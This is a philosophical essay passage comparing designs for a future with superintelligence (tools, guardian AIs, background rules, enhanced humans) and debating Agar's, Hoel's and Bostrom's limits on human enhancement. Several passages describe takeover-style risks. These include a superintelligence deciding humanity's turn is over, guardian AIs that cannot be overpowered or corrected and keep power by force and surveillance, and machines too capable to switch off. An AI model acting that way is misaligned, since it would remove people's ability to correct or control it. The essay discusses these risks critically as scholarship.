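Yudkowsky proposes that the first superintelligence should not be a person. He had already written in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for what he wanted than "Artificial Intelligence". Such an optimiser steers the world towards certain outcomes, and might do so without having any experiences. One reason to build it without experiences is that creating a new kind of sentient mind can't be undone. Another is that a sentient superintelligence might conclude that humanity's turn was over and its own had begun.

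Removing the AI's personhood doesn't give people anything to do, though. If an unconscious optimiser replaced Aslan and made every important decision, the children in Narnia would still have little influence on what happened. So the optimiser must also leave some outcomes to people, and Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) tries to work out what kind of help would allow this.

Suppose an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself. It gives you $250 and leaves. You seem to have earned 99.975% of the money. But if the AI had predicted that you would stay in bed, it would have given you the whole million. Let E be what you would earn without help, up to $1,000,000. Then:

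- An AI that tops you up gives you 1,000,000 − E, so your total is always $1,000,000.
- An AI that gives everyone a million gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, so your total is 1,000,000 + E.

Working harder makes you no richer under the top-up, but under the flat gift every dollar you earn adds to your total. The AI that gives the flat gift therefore interferes less with your life, even though it is more generous. The top-up removes your control over how much you end up with, but you still did the work that earned the $999,750, just as a lifeguard still saves a boy whom someone else would have saved.

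*Free to Optimize* also warns that people might never become capable if they knew an AI would rescue them from every mistake. This sometimes happens to the children of very rich parents, who know that a trust fund will look after them. The AI could pretend that it wouldn't help, but Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not merely to believe that they do.

Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could help by improving the rules people live under and then leaving people alone. The rules would have to be stable, and simple enough for people to understand and use. Gravity, for example, has no exceptions, so instead of praying for one, engineers learn how it works and build aeroplanes that fly. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines a beneficial superintelligence that sets up such a world, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it any more.

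For example, one rule might be that no infection can kill anyone. Doctors would lose some of their work, but people would still have to run schools, settle quarrels and decide whom to marry. This partly answers the objection that keeping people useful means keeping others in need. The rules could remove the worst needs and leave the problems that people would rather solve for themselves. Someone would still have to decide which problems those are, and a lonely man might not agree that loneliness should be one of them.

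A commenter on the post made a more technical objection that the rules we'd want concern things like injury and consent, which aren't terms in physics, so applying them might take a mind. People would then be living under an alien judge rather than a law of nature. Someone replied that human judges also reason in complicated ways, but we can predict them because we reason similarly. So the proposal is workable only if the machine's judgments stay as predictable to us as a good judge's.

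### Four designs compared

In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, Steven Byrnes sorts the futures that people in AI safety hope for into four visions, which he admits are caricatures. In the first, helper AIs do what particular humans want, and in the second, autonomous AIs do whatever they think best. In the third, people raise the intelligence of biological brains, and in the fourth, they don't build such powerful AI at all.

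Byrnes's vision of autonomous AIs could include both the Culture's Minds and Yudkowsky's background optimiser, but the two are better treated separately because they leave people in such different positions. Anyone who wants humans to remain the most intelligent beings would need both of his last two visions. Byrnes doubts that enhanced brains could compete with computer chips, because neurons are slow and a skull holds only so many of them, so people would also have to stop anyone from building superior AI.

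| Design | Who decides | What is left for humans to do | Is the AI someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Whoever gives the instructions | Choosing goals and checking results, if they can keep up | Not by intention, but it might be |
| Governing guardians | The AIs, with as much human say as they allow | Anything people enjoy, though little of importance depends on it | Yes, in the Culture |
| Background rules | The AI or its designers choose the rules, and people decide the rest | Solving problems that the rules leave open | No, if the design works |
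| Enhanced humans without autonomous AI | Humans, perhaps mainly the most enhanced | Everything, including science and government | No autonomous AI exists |

The designs differ more in who makes the decisions than in how much human work they require. An AI that was a perfect tool would make surveyors and surgeons as redundant as an AI guardian would, so anyone who thinks meaning depends on being needed at work should be unhappy with both. Only the design with enhanced humans and no autonomous AI would clearly keep people useful in that way, and even then, people who refused enhancement might be unable to find work.

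AI tools appeal to people who mind losing control more than losing work. But Byrnes sees no sharp line between a tool and an autonomous AI. Some AIs would fall in between, acting like parents who ask for people's opinions but sometimes overrule them for their own good. He also points out that people describe AI helpers inconsistently, saying humans will supervise them closely when discussing safety but assuming they will work at full machine speed when discussing usefulness.

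A reader commenting on *Four visions of Transformative AI success* says that AI would have to do at least 97% of the tasks to speed up research 30-fold. If humans do a fraction h of the work at their old pace and AI does the rest instantly, the project can go at most 1/h times as fast, so a 30-fold speedup requires h to be at most 1/30, or about 3.3%. A thirty-month project would then take one month, in which humans could do only one month's work, including all the checking.

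Guardians avoid that bottleneck, but the outcome then depends on their values. Byrnes calls this a "single point of failure", and adds that it is hard to say what an autonomous AI should aim for when no human understands the situation well enough to have an opinion. He hopefully compares people under a guardian to infants, retired people and pets, who often live well because others care about them. He worries little about purposelessness, for much the same reasons as Bostrom. His greater concerns are that a guardian might not care about people and that most people alive today never agreed to have one.

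He also strongly expects powerful AIs to be conscious whether or not anyone wants them to be, though he calls this view controversial. If he is right, Yudkowsky's impersonal optimiser may be impossible, and a world full of obedient tools might be a slave society. People in it could have meaningful lives, as many slave owners presumably did, but they would be doing something terribly wrong.

Background rules seem the best design in theory because they protect people and still leave them something to decide, but nobody knows how to build them. Someone who wants to stop short of the superhuman would probably choose enhanced humans, but that design keeps humans in charge only if every country gives up autonomous AI, and Vinge's argument about competition suggests that some country won't.

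### What the developers say they intend

On 1 May 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that his company wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The philosopher Émile Torres, in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), replies that Altman has predicted something else for years. In 2016, Altman told *The New Yorker* that he would love to have his brain uploaded. In 2017, he wrote that humans could either be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or find a way to merge with the machines. A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer used.

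The quotations don't support Torres's inference that Altman expects a rich minority to merge with machines and everyone else to disappear. Altman may have changed his mind in nine years, and he could hope that people will merge with machines without wanting machines to replace them, though Torres is right that a digital mind might differ so much from us that the result would be similar. The quotations also don't support Torres's claim that slavery and elimination are part of Altman's best case.

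Torres has a stronger point in OpenAI's own definition of artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI it aims to build: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system could still be a tool in the sense that it obeys its owner, but an employer could use it to replace most of the staff, whatever Altman intends.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the Culture's values a winning strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He may mean the Culture's tolerance and generosity rather than rule by Minds, but a company that got the Culture's technology without its Minds' kindness would get very different results.

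Torres also thinks people are drifting into dependence without deciding to. Torres asked a class of 350 students to raise a hand if they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment, and two-thirds did. This doesn't show how many students cheated, since many of them could have had the same few classmates in mind. But Torres and a fellow teacher had told the students not to use chatbots this way, and some apparently did anyway. If habits can change like this in a classroom, a company's stated design may not determine how a society ends up using AI.

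### Whether people could keep to a design

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could lose control of their civilisation even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Governments and markets serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and markets can't function without people. A shop, for instance, needs customers with wages. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60% of national income, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did the work, people would lose the wages that give them influence as customers, and governments funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters.

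Competition could bring this about without anyone wanting it. Suppose companies where humans approve every important decision make up 95% of an economy and grow by 5% a year, while companies that let AI decide make up the other 5% and grow by 15% a year. After 20 years the AI-run companies make up about a quarter of the economy, and after 40 years about two-thirds, even if no company changes its policy. In practice the change would be faster, because human-run companies would copy their rivals or go bankrupt.

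A government could stop this with a tax that slowed the AI-run companies' growth to 5%. But Kulveit and colleagues expect those companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the tax harder to pass each year. People would also stop learning skills they expected machines to take over. A student who thinks AI will do all the mathematics has less reason to spend ten years learning it, which leaves the country with fewer people who can check the AI's work.

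Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich while AIs make nearly all the economic decisions, so the retired surveyor can go on reading Homer in comfort. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and materials, and she may be unable to pay for heating. Her life becomes bad to live only in the second case, but Kulveit and colleagues think the first would still be an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own goals.

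Some people expect trade to protect humans even from machines that are better at everything. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* cited the economic argument that a more productive country still gains by trading with a less productive one. Another commenter replied with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, and a human can make one of either. Together they might make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. If the human's land and energy went to a second Mind instead, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. Trade therefore gives the machines a reason to deal with a human who already exists, but no reason to leave her the resources she needs to live.

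In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out how people would react. In these accounts, every change reinforces the next and nothing counteracts them, although people have often fought over new technology. Beliefs alone can cause a sudden change. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, people who expect superintelligence might organise against it long before it exists. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

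He somewhat overstates what the earlier paper leaves out. It considers whether people would notice and coordinate, and argues that they might not manage to, because economic pressure also changes politics and culture. So the disagreement is about how strong the resistance would be and how soon it would come. Jedlička has a good point about timing, because workers can still strike and voters still pay most of the taxes. If people resist while this is true, they may be able to keep AI as a tool.

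Resistance could also end badly, since a frightened government might use AI to put down protests against AI. Jedlička borrows a historian's image of technology as opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through. The image fits a single society better than several rival countries, because one country's refusal doesn't stop the others from walking through. His argument shows that gradual disempowerment isn't inevitable, but he doesn't claim that the alternatives are all better.

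Tools are the most exposed to this process, because people have to keep choosing human control while their competitors gain by giving it up. A guardian, or an AI that enforces background rules, could protect human roles by stopping the competition, but only if nobody could overpower it. People might then never be able to correct its mistakes. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* reads Banks's Culture as such a society, where the founding Minds have fixed their own values in place and keep power through force and surveillance. A society could try to avoid this by letting people vote to switch the guardian off, but companies that wanted to compete without limits would then have a strong reason to campaign for switching it off.

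## Where enhancement should stop: Agar's limit and Hoel's Shakespeare test

People who doubt that a good design for living alongside superintelligence would last have a reason to stop before anyone builds superintelligence or becomes superintelligent, but they have to say where to stop. A useful limit would allow better health and a sharper memory but rule out anything that would destroy human emotions or the meaning of human lives. The philosopher Nicholas Agar puts the limit close to the best that humans can do now. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, puts it at the point where people could no longer make sense of Shakespeare.

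### Agar's limit and the reason for it

Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". He rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond those levels. Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021) quotes these definitions from Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), along with Agar's remark that enhancement is generally good but people can have too much of it. Agar's earlier benchmarks for the human maximum were Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122. A genetic change that made an ordinary runner as fast as an Olympic finalist would be moderate, and one that let her keep up with a cheetah would be radical.

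Agar used to be more relaxed about this. In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), he defended parents who want to enhance their children, and seemed to agree that enhanced people would find meaning in harder projects and more complex art, according to Bronstein (2010), who reviewed his next book for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. That book, Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010), argues against radical enhancement. Its central idea is species-relativism, the view that some experiences have value for humans because of the kind of beings humans are. The argument runs roughly like this:

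1. What is valuable for a being depends partly on what kind of being it is.
2. Certain experiences, such as lasting relationships and coping with adversity, are valuable for humans in this way.
3. Radical enhancement would turn a human into another kind of being, for whom those experiences would be impossible or would no longer have that value.
4. So a human who chose it would give up things that are valuable for her.
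5. So she has a strong reason not to choose it.

Long relationships are one of Agar's examples. Suppose a couple have been married for forty years, and part of what they treasure is being able to follow each other's thoughts. The wife then begins to expand her intelligence without limit, and expects to live for thousands of years. A century later, she might remember the marriage as an adult remembers a friend from nursery school. She might still be happy, with pleasures her husband could never understand. But Agar claims that when she is deciding whether to enhance herself, she has little reason to give up her marriage for pleasures suited to the being she would become.

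Bronstein makes a similar point about apes. Chimpanzees groom each other for lice and fish for ants with sticks, and few humans would much enjoy either. We don't think less of the chimpanzee's pleasures for that reason, and a chimpanzee has no reason to want ours.

The third step is the weakest, because Agar limits changes by their size, but the losses he fears depend on what a change does. If both spouses stayed vigorous until the age of 200 and kept their ordinary minds, they could have a longer marriage, which is more of what Agar values, yet his limit would forbid the longer life. Giving one spouse unlimited intelligence is much more likely to end the marriage. Agar also worries that people who live forever and keep changing would lose the stable identity that human adults have, but that worry is about constant change, not long life.

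Species-relativism also supports the case against superintelligent machines less than one might expect. A person who lives alongside such a machine is still human, so whatever is valuable for her as a human is still valuable. Agar objects to such machines mainly because even a friendly one might find good reasons to eliminate us.

### Hoel's test

In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2022), Hoel proposes judging any future civilisation by whether its life still resembles anything in Shakespeare and whether its members could still appreciate his plays. If they couldn't, he thinks, families, lovers and enemies must have changed beyond recognition. He compares this to leaving a baby in its crib at night and finding an indescribable creature there in the morning.

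Hoel treats keeping humanity human as a basic moral principle that doesn't depend on other goals such as happiness, but he also gives reasons to accept it. The citizens of *Brave New World* are happy on their drugs, but we still call their world a dystopia because they lack human relationships. He also thinks human ethics stops applying to beings who are too unlike us. We know why murdering a person is wrong, but he doubts that "murder" means anything for a digital mind that can copy itself without limit.

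Hoel calls inhuman futures horrors, but if human ethics can't judge an inhuman civilisation, it can't condemn one either. He could reply that such futures are horrors for us, because we would lose something we care about. That reply is fair, but it makes his principle much more like Agar's, since it starts from what humans value now. *Brave New World* doesn't quite support Hoel either. It shows that relationships matter, but it can't show that being human matters, because its citizens are still human.

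He applies the test to four possible futures and names each after a thinker. In Nietzsche's future, rich parents choose their children's genes. In Turing's, AIs that may not be conscious take over. In the future of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who imagined humanity forming a global brain, people link their brains until they merge into one mind. Hoel rejects all three and sides with Shakespeare's, in which history continues. He admits that this future is a horror too, because it would include racism, religious wars and perhaps another holocaust.

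His objection to chosen genes uses a formula from evolutionary biology. On this account, a gene that makes its bearer help others can spread when

rb + Be > c

Here c is the gene's cost to its bearer, b is the benefit to relatives, r is how closely they are related, and Be is the further benefit to the group. Suppose a gene for courage costs its bearer 3, gives relatives a benefit of 2 at a relatedness of ½, and gives the group 4. The left side is 1 + 4 = 5, which is more than 3, so evolution can favour the gene. Parents who care only about their own family weigh a benefit of 1 against a cost of 3 and leave the gene out. If every parent does this, the group loses its courage, even though each couple has made a sensible choice. Hoel acknowledges that biologists disagree about whether groups are really units of selection. A simpler objection is that most parents want kind children as well as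 successful ones.

The test works best against the merged mind, which could hardly know what it is like to be Romeo waiting for Juliet. It is much less clear that the test excludes superior individuals. An adult can enjoy a nursery rhyme, and a being far cleverer than any human might get more out of *King Lear* than we do. Passing the test also doesn't make a society good, since theatres in Nazi Germany regularly staged Shakespeare.

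Agar and Hoel can easily seem to be drawing the same line in different words. A few cases show that they aren't.

| Change | Agar's limit | Hoel's test |
|---|---|---|
| A memory as good as the best human memory today | Allows it | Passes |
| A healthy life of 500 years | Rules it out | Probably passes |
| Running as fast as a cheetah | Rules it out | Probably passes |
| Children with genes chosen for looks, intelligence and ambition, all within the human range | Allows it | Hoel fears it would fail |
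| Thousands of brains merged into one mind | Rules it out, if it far exceeds human ability | Fails |

Hoel thinks people who had eliminated disease or even death could probably still find Shakespeare relevant, and points out that many characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal. He is stricter than Agar about gene editing. He would allow it to fix genetic diseases but wants great caution about anything else, even if everyone stays within the human range.

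A commenter on Hoel's essay thinks humanness is the first thing we should get rid of. In the commenter's view, humans ruin their surroundings because evolution made them feel small inconveniences now more keenly than future catastrophes, and editing out that bias might save us. People who took the future more seriously would have less in common with Macbeth, but they could probably still follow the play. So Hoel's test allows much more improvement than his slogan "humans forever" suggests.

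### Bostrom's series of small gains

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom denies that enhancement has a good stopping place within the human range. He tells a story of someone becoming posthuman, in which the early gains are ordinary. The person's bad knee is cured, and they give up four hours of television a day to play in a jazz band and write a first novel. Bostrom says this life is getting better by any reasonable criteria. Ordinary people already want each of these gains, and he sees no reason why the gains should stop being good once they pass the present human maximum.

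Bostrom supports this by observing that people with a gift for music usually work harder to improve their musical ability than people with no ear. Money and fame are part of the reason, but he guesses that the pattern would hold even among prisoners in solitary confinement who had instruments. An extra $100 means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but an extra bit of musical ability doesn't seem to mean less to a musician than to a beginner. Bostrom thinks it implausible that more ability would be rewarding all the way up to the human maximum and then worthless just above it.

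The evidence for the pattern is anecdotal, as he says. He also notes that people may have become good at music because they wanted it unusually badly, in which case their enthusiasm is little evidence of what the ability is worth. A trend within a range can also reverse outside it, just as a cool bath gets more pleasant as it warms but eventually scalds. Agar only has to claim that value falls somewhere well beyond the maximum, not that it vanishes just above it.

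The bather notices the bad step and can get out. The problem is more serious if every step seems good to the person taking it. Bostrom mentions in passing that his character stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football, and finds new friends with more important interests. Suppose a man takes three steps like this. Each adds 3 points of understanding but makes him somewhat less close to the people he grew up with. As he changes, he also comes to care less about that closeness.

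| Step | Understanding | Closeness | Weight he gives closeness when he takes the step | Value of the step to him then | Value by the weights he began with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 | 2 | 3 − 2 = +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +3 | −2 | 1 | 3 − 2 = +1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| 3 | +3 | −4 | ½ | 3 − 2 = +1 | 3 − 8 = −5 |
| Total | +9 | −7 | | | −5 |

He approves of every step when he takes it, but he ends up 5 points worse off by the values he started with, and 5½ points better off by the values he held at the last step. So a series of good steps guarantees a good result only if the same standard applies throughout. If B is better than A and C is better than B by the same standard, then C is better than A by that standard.

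A change of values isn't always a loss, though. We call it growing up when children stop caring about toy trains, but not when a gambler stops caring about his children. The difference seems to lie partly in how the change came about, and in whether the person would have approved of it beforehand if he had understood it. The man in the table might accept in advance that he would drift away from his friends because he had new things to say and they wouldn't listen. But he would be right to refuse a treatment that simply dulled his affection for them.

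Bostrom can accept all this. He claims only that becoming posthuman *could* be very good for most people, and in his story affection deepens, so the loss in the table need not occur. But his argument doesn't show that the next step on offer belongs to a good series. Agar, by contrast, needs to show that radical enhancement would usually destroy what humans value, and examples of how it might do so are not enough.

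Some evidence suggests that people exaggerate such losses when they imagine them. Bostrom points out that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than become paraplegic, while most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He also cites a survey of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time in return for excellent health. People who have become paraplegic can judge the loss especially well because they remember both conditions. A posthuman might also be able to judge well, provided she still understood what had mattered to her as a human.

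### Agar, Bostrom and Hughes

Agar, Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes argued about this in letters to the *Hastings Center Report* in 2007. Vaccari quotes the exchange in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*. Bostrom wrote that if we examine our values carefully, we will find some "whose full realization would require that we possess posthuman capacities". His claim rests on a theory that something is a value for you if you would value it once you were fully acquainted with it. Agar had illustrated the theory with a music lover who has never heard Bach's Mass in B Minor. The Mass may already be among his musical values, because he would love it if he got to know it.

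Bostrom extends this to experiences that no human brain can have. Agar compared him to a home buyer ready "to purchase sight unseen". He added that the theory would count far too many things as valuable. A posthuman with a highly developed sense of smell might find the smell of dog excrement a fine pleasure, but that gives parents no reason to alter their children to enjoy it too.

The reply is funny and mostly right. A music lover could come to love the Mass just by hearing it, but she would need a different nose and different tastes to love the smell of dung. If we already value whatever we would enjoy after a big enough alteration, then we value almost anything. Bostrom could narrow the theory to experiences that extend something a person already cares about. The music lover has some reason to want to hear more of music's structure, and nobody has a comparable reason to want to relish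 dung. But the narrower theory supports only changes that she can recognise as more of what she loves, which is far less than a move to an unimaginable posthuman life.

Hughes predicts a democracy in which humans, chimpanzees and posthumans have common rights because they are all persons. According to Bronstein, Agar asks how this would come about, given that chimpanzees have no political rights today and even animal-rights activists put humans first in an emergency. The comparison between chimpanzees among humans and humans among posthumans is worrying but imperfect, because humans can state their claims, make promises and object when others break theirs. Whether that would be enough depends on how much posthumans would care, and Agar is right that Hughes can't just assume they would.

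### No duty to stay human, and no sharp edge

Eirik Falao devoted a thesis to *Humanity's End*. As Falao summarises it, Agar fears that radical enhancement would alienate us from ourselves, from the people we love and from experiences that matter to humans. Falao objects that the argument is circular, because being human doesn't require you to remain human. He also objects that we have no clear definition of being human.

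The charge of circularity is only half right. A mother has a real reason to care for her son because she is his mother, even though somebody else wouldn't have that reason. In the same way, a person's human attachments can give her a reason to stay human, but not a duty, and the reason is only as strong as the attachments. Someone with few ties who longs to understand the universe might reasonably decide otherwise. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Blackford quotes, asks why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human". Agar has no answer for a person who does chafe, so his argument isn't a good basis for a law that would stop her.

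Human nature doesn't supply a limit on enhancement either. Allen Buchanan, another philosopher Blackford discusses, observes that we can already judge some parts of human nature to be bad, such as our readiness for violence. So we must have some standard of goodness apart from human nature. He sees nothing wrong with changing the bad parts if we can do it without endangering the good ones. That is hard, because the same trait may have both good and bad effects. A person who could never feel anger might be less violent, but she might also stop protecting her friends.

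Falao's complaint about definitions matters less than it seems, because a limit can be useful even if cases just either side of it barely differ. Speed limits are useful although driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50. Agar also deliberately argues about clear cases. Blackford agrees that people could dispute whether using drugs to run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds was moderate or radical enhancement, but that running like a cheetah would clearly be radical.

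A more awkward problem is that Agar's limit may move. Suppose "close to what is currently possible" means no more than 10% above the record, and that enhanced people still count as human. Calment lived to 122, so the limit would be 134. Once someone reached 134, it would rise to 148, and after ten rounds it would be about 316. To prevent this, Agar would have to base the limit permanently on people without enhancement. He would then have to explain why their abilities should limit everyone who comes later.

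Agar could appeal to biology, since he defines a species as a group whose members are normally able and willing to reproduce with one another. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, objects that this concept suits the evolutionary past better than a future in which laboratories move genes between species, and that it can't apply to beings that don't reproduce sexually, which would include AIs. The definition also divides people in the wrong places. A small change to the chromosomes could prevent two groups from having children together even if they still loved the same things and laughed at the same jokes, while a woman who had become a thousand times more intelligent might still be able to have a child with her neighbour.

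In Overcoming Bias' *Avoid “Posthuman” Label*, Robin Hanson objects that talk of a progression from human to transhuman to posthuman turns our descendants into "others" who seem to deserve less of our help and loyalty. People who talk this way rarely say which traits those descendants would lack. Hanson quotes the bioethicist David Lawrence, who notes that we are already post-Bronze Age and post-internet humans, and that nobody thinks these changes altered our worth.

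Hanson also expects our descendants to be generous to us. He says we count our ancestors of the last million years as part of "us", although many of them might have rejected us. That is some comfort, but our remote ancestors are dead and want nothing from us. A posthuman might feel as warmly about humans in general and still resent those living on land she could use.

He is right to demand that critics name the traits, and Agar and Hoel can partly do so. Their lists include lasting relationships, a stable identity, courage in adversity, and love between parents and children. But once they have a list, the limit should protect the things on it, and neither the human maximum nor the word "human" adds much. A change of any size would be acceptable if it left all of them intact, but not if it destroyed parental love. Whether such feelings could survive in a mind without a human body is a separate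 question, and so is whether we may prefer human heirs to artificial ones.

### Judging posthuman lives from here

A list of traits helps only if people can predict how a change would affect those traits. Bostrom allows that some pairs of lives may be too different to compare, and claims only that one life is definitely better in some pairs. That leaves open whether anyone can compare a good human life with the life of a being whose main joys we can't imagine.

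Roden thinks nobody can make that comparison yet. He defines "posthuman" by origin and independence rather than ability. He describes humans as living in a planet-wide network with their languages, cities, machines and domestic animals. Anything that depends on this network and helps it work, even a toothbrush, is part of what he calls the Wide Human. A posthuman is something that came out of the network, directly or by descent, and has become able to survive and multiply outside it because of technical changes. Roden calls this separation a disconnection.

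Under this definition, a superintelligent machine that still relied on human engineers and power stations would not be posthuman, while a much less intelligent one that had become independent of humans would be. The definition also leaves open what posthumans would be like. Some might have no sense of being a self whose life can go well or badly. Others might think without anything resembling sentences, and gradually stop communicating with people who can't.

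Roden argues from this openness that we can't assess a disconnection in advance. He expects that nobody could work out its character from the starting conditions, so people would have to let the process run to find out. His historical example is the formal logic of George Boole and Gottlob Frege, which later supplied the basis for programming languages. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have foreseen its effects on the world. Roden doesn't think posthumans would be incomprehensible in principle. Once some existed, people could study them, and beings who were part human and part posthuman might interpret between the two groups.

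Roden then argues that because our technology might produce posthumans, we have a duty to evaluate them, and because we can evaluate them only once they exist, we have an interest in making or becoming them. This doesn't follow without a further premise about the risks. A doctor may need to know how deadly a new virus is, and she would learn this from an epidemic, but that gives her no reason to start one. Roden concedes that some disconnections could be very bad for humans, and claims only that contributing to one is compatible with a reasonable degree of caution.

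Vaccari starts from a similar premise, that nobody can say what posthumans would value, but reaches a calmer conclusion. He argues that posthumanity therefore can't be a reason for doing anything. The future would also result from countless separate choices by people with different ideas of a good life, so a person who assents to posthumanity can't tell what she is assenting to. Vaccari is writing mainly against Bostrom, but he says the same objection defeats opponents who reject enhancement because they think posthumanity would be dreadful. He thinks people should judge each technology on its own merits and leave speculation about posthumanity to science fiction.

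He is persuasive about the remote future, where hope and dread are both guesses, but less so about the early part of Bostrom's story. We know a good deal about being healthy at 60, and we can reasonably suppose that the same health at 160 would often be worth having. An unknown can also be a reason not to act, as it is for a hiker who can't see what lies beyond a ledge.

### Does ignorance favour stopping?

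In *Humanity's End*, Agar puts the burden of proof on those who favour radical enhancement, who must show that their happy scenarios are very probable as well as possible. Roden answers that an extreme version of this rule defeats itself. Almost every decision about technology has uncertain long-term effects, including the decision to give a technology up, so a rule against uncertainty would forbid stopping as well as going on. A milder rule would require some evidence of harm before anyone intervened, but Roden thinks evidence about a disconnection will appear only when the technology is nearly ready.

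Not knowing whether a change would be good or bad is not, by itself, a reason for or against making it. Suppose a change is equally likely to make people's lives 100 points better or 100 points worse. The average is zero, so making the change is neither better nor worse than staying put. But if people can try the change first, and lose only 10 points by reversing it when it turns out badly, they can expect to gain ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45 points. Ignorance is therefore a reason to prefer small trials that people can undo over an irreversible change, which gives up the chance to learn before committing.

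Waiting can also do great harm. Vaccari quotes Bostrom's point that about 150,000 people die every day without having had access to the technologies that might make them posthuman. But much of what those people lacked lies well within Agar's limit, since medicine that kept nearly everyone healthy until 100 would still be moderate enhancement. Pausing at his limit for a few decades would mainly deprive people of the years beyond about 120. That would be a serious loss to anyone who would have lived them, though far smaller than one might infer from the total number of deaths.

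Blackford, who has more sympathy for radical enhancement than Agar does, also prefers small steps to a sudden transformation. He thinks we may have to act on the values we have now, though those values usually include some willingness to let them change. Small steps don't remove the danger shown in the table of the man and his friends, since he took small steps too, but they do give him places to stop. The man could write down at the start what he would hate to lose and ask an unenhanced friend to check on him. Best of all, he could return to his old self for a while and see whether he still approved. That test might fail for a very large change, because a human brain may be unable to hold the memory of what the larger mind enjoyed.

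A superintelligent machine offers fewer chances of this kind. An enhanced volunteer can return and tell her family what it was like, and if she regrets it, the mistake mostly affects her. People who built a machine far more intelligent than themselves might not be able to switch it off, and everyone would live with the result, including those who never agreed to the experiment. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for such machines than for longer lives or better memories, whether one prefers Agar's limit or Hoel's test.

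## Whether love and other emotions would survive without human biology

Agar and Hoel both want to protect love between parents and children, lasting relationships and courage, all of which involve feeling. People who expect posthuman minds to lose these feelings point to different causes: substrate, choice and selection. A mind without a living body might be unable to love at all. People who could edit their own desires might gradually remove love without meaning to. And minds that spent no time or energy on love might multiply faster than minds that did, until hardly any of the loving ones were left. A person can believe in any one of these causes without the others, and they need different remedies.

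### Lichdar and the emulated brain

In the LessWrong comments on *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, Lichdar writes that love, caring and family are "part and parcel of the biological body". He thinks enhanced humans whose bodies were still mostly biological would keep these even if their values changed a good deal, but that digital minds would not, because very different pressures would have shaped them. In his view, people value trust because others can deceive them, and admire heroism because they are easy to kill. In other comments, he says he wants to die so that his children can replace him, and fears that immortality would weaken the values that come from reproduction.

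Another participant replied that people who have been paralysed in all four limbs since birth can love. If someone replaced such a person's brain with an exact computer emulation that had similar connections to the outside world, the participant argued, the emulation would surely still love the same people. The participant granted that engineers could also build a digital mind with nothing like human values, so its values would depend on how they made it.

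Lichdar was not persuaded. He wrote that a paralysed person could easily die without help and so has every reason to express love, while a digital copy would need less care and might be more interested in getting a different body. He also denied that the mind comes from the brain alone, arguing that someone on a steady drip of cocaine becomes a very different person although the brain is the same.

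The other participant was baffled, because cocaine changes people by changing how their brains work. They argued that, by the same reasoning, torque doesn't come from a car's engine, since an engine thrown into the ocean produces none. Lichdar happily accepted the comparison and replied that moving a mind into a computer would be like putting an engine in the ocean and expecting torque.

But an engine stops under water because it lacks air, and it would run on the seabed if someone piped in enough. So the question is what a brain needs from its surroundings in order to love, and whether a computer could supply it. Lichdar admits that copying might work if someone reproduced all the biological conditions. He also appeals to the holobiont, an organism considered together with the microbes that live in and on it. If gut bacteria affect a person's moods, an emulation that ignored them would be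 inaccurate. That makes emulation harder, but it doesn't show that the bacteria have to be real rather than simulated.

Lichdar's point about needs is better, but it concerns vulnerability, not biology. A woman with a biological body who never aged, never fell ill and wanted no children would have few of the needs he describes, while a digital mind that had no backup and relied on its neighbours to keep it running would have several. Lichdar partly recognises this, since he worries about immortality as well as computers. By his reasoning, though, the enhanced humans he favours could also lose love if their enhancements made them safe enough.

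Love can also outlast the need that produced it. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped children survive, yet adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes, and a mother does not stop loving her son when he can feed himself. An exact emulation of her would start out loving him, and she would have no reason to stop just because she no longer needed his help. If she lost that love over the following centuries, it would be because of something that happened to her after the copying.

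Another commenter rejected Lichdar's premise, arguing that human values come from a few simple, general sources, which a digital mind could presumably share. Someone then asked whether the main source might be empowerment, a general drive to gain influence over one's surroundings, and quoted a passage that derives curiosity, ambition and even fun from it. The passage makes an exception for sexual attraction and the related mechanisms of empathy, love and altruism. So even if the theory is correct, it gives less reason to expect love in a digital mind than curiosity or ambition.

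### What the body contributes

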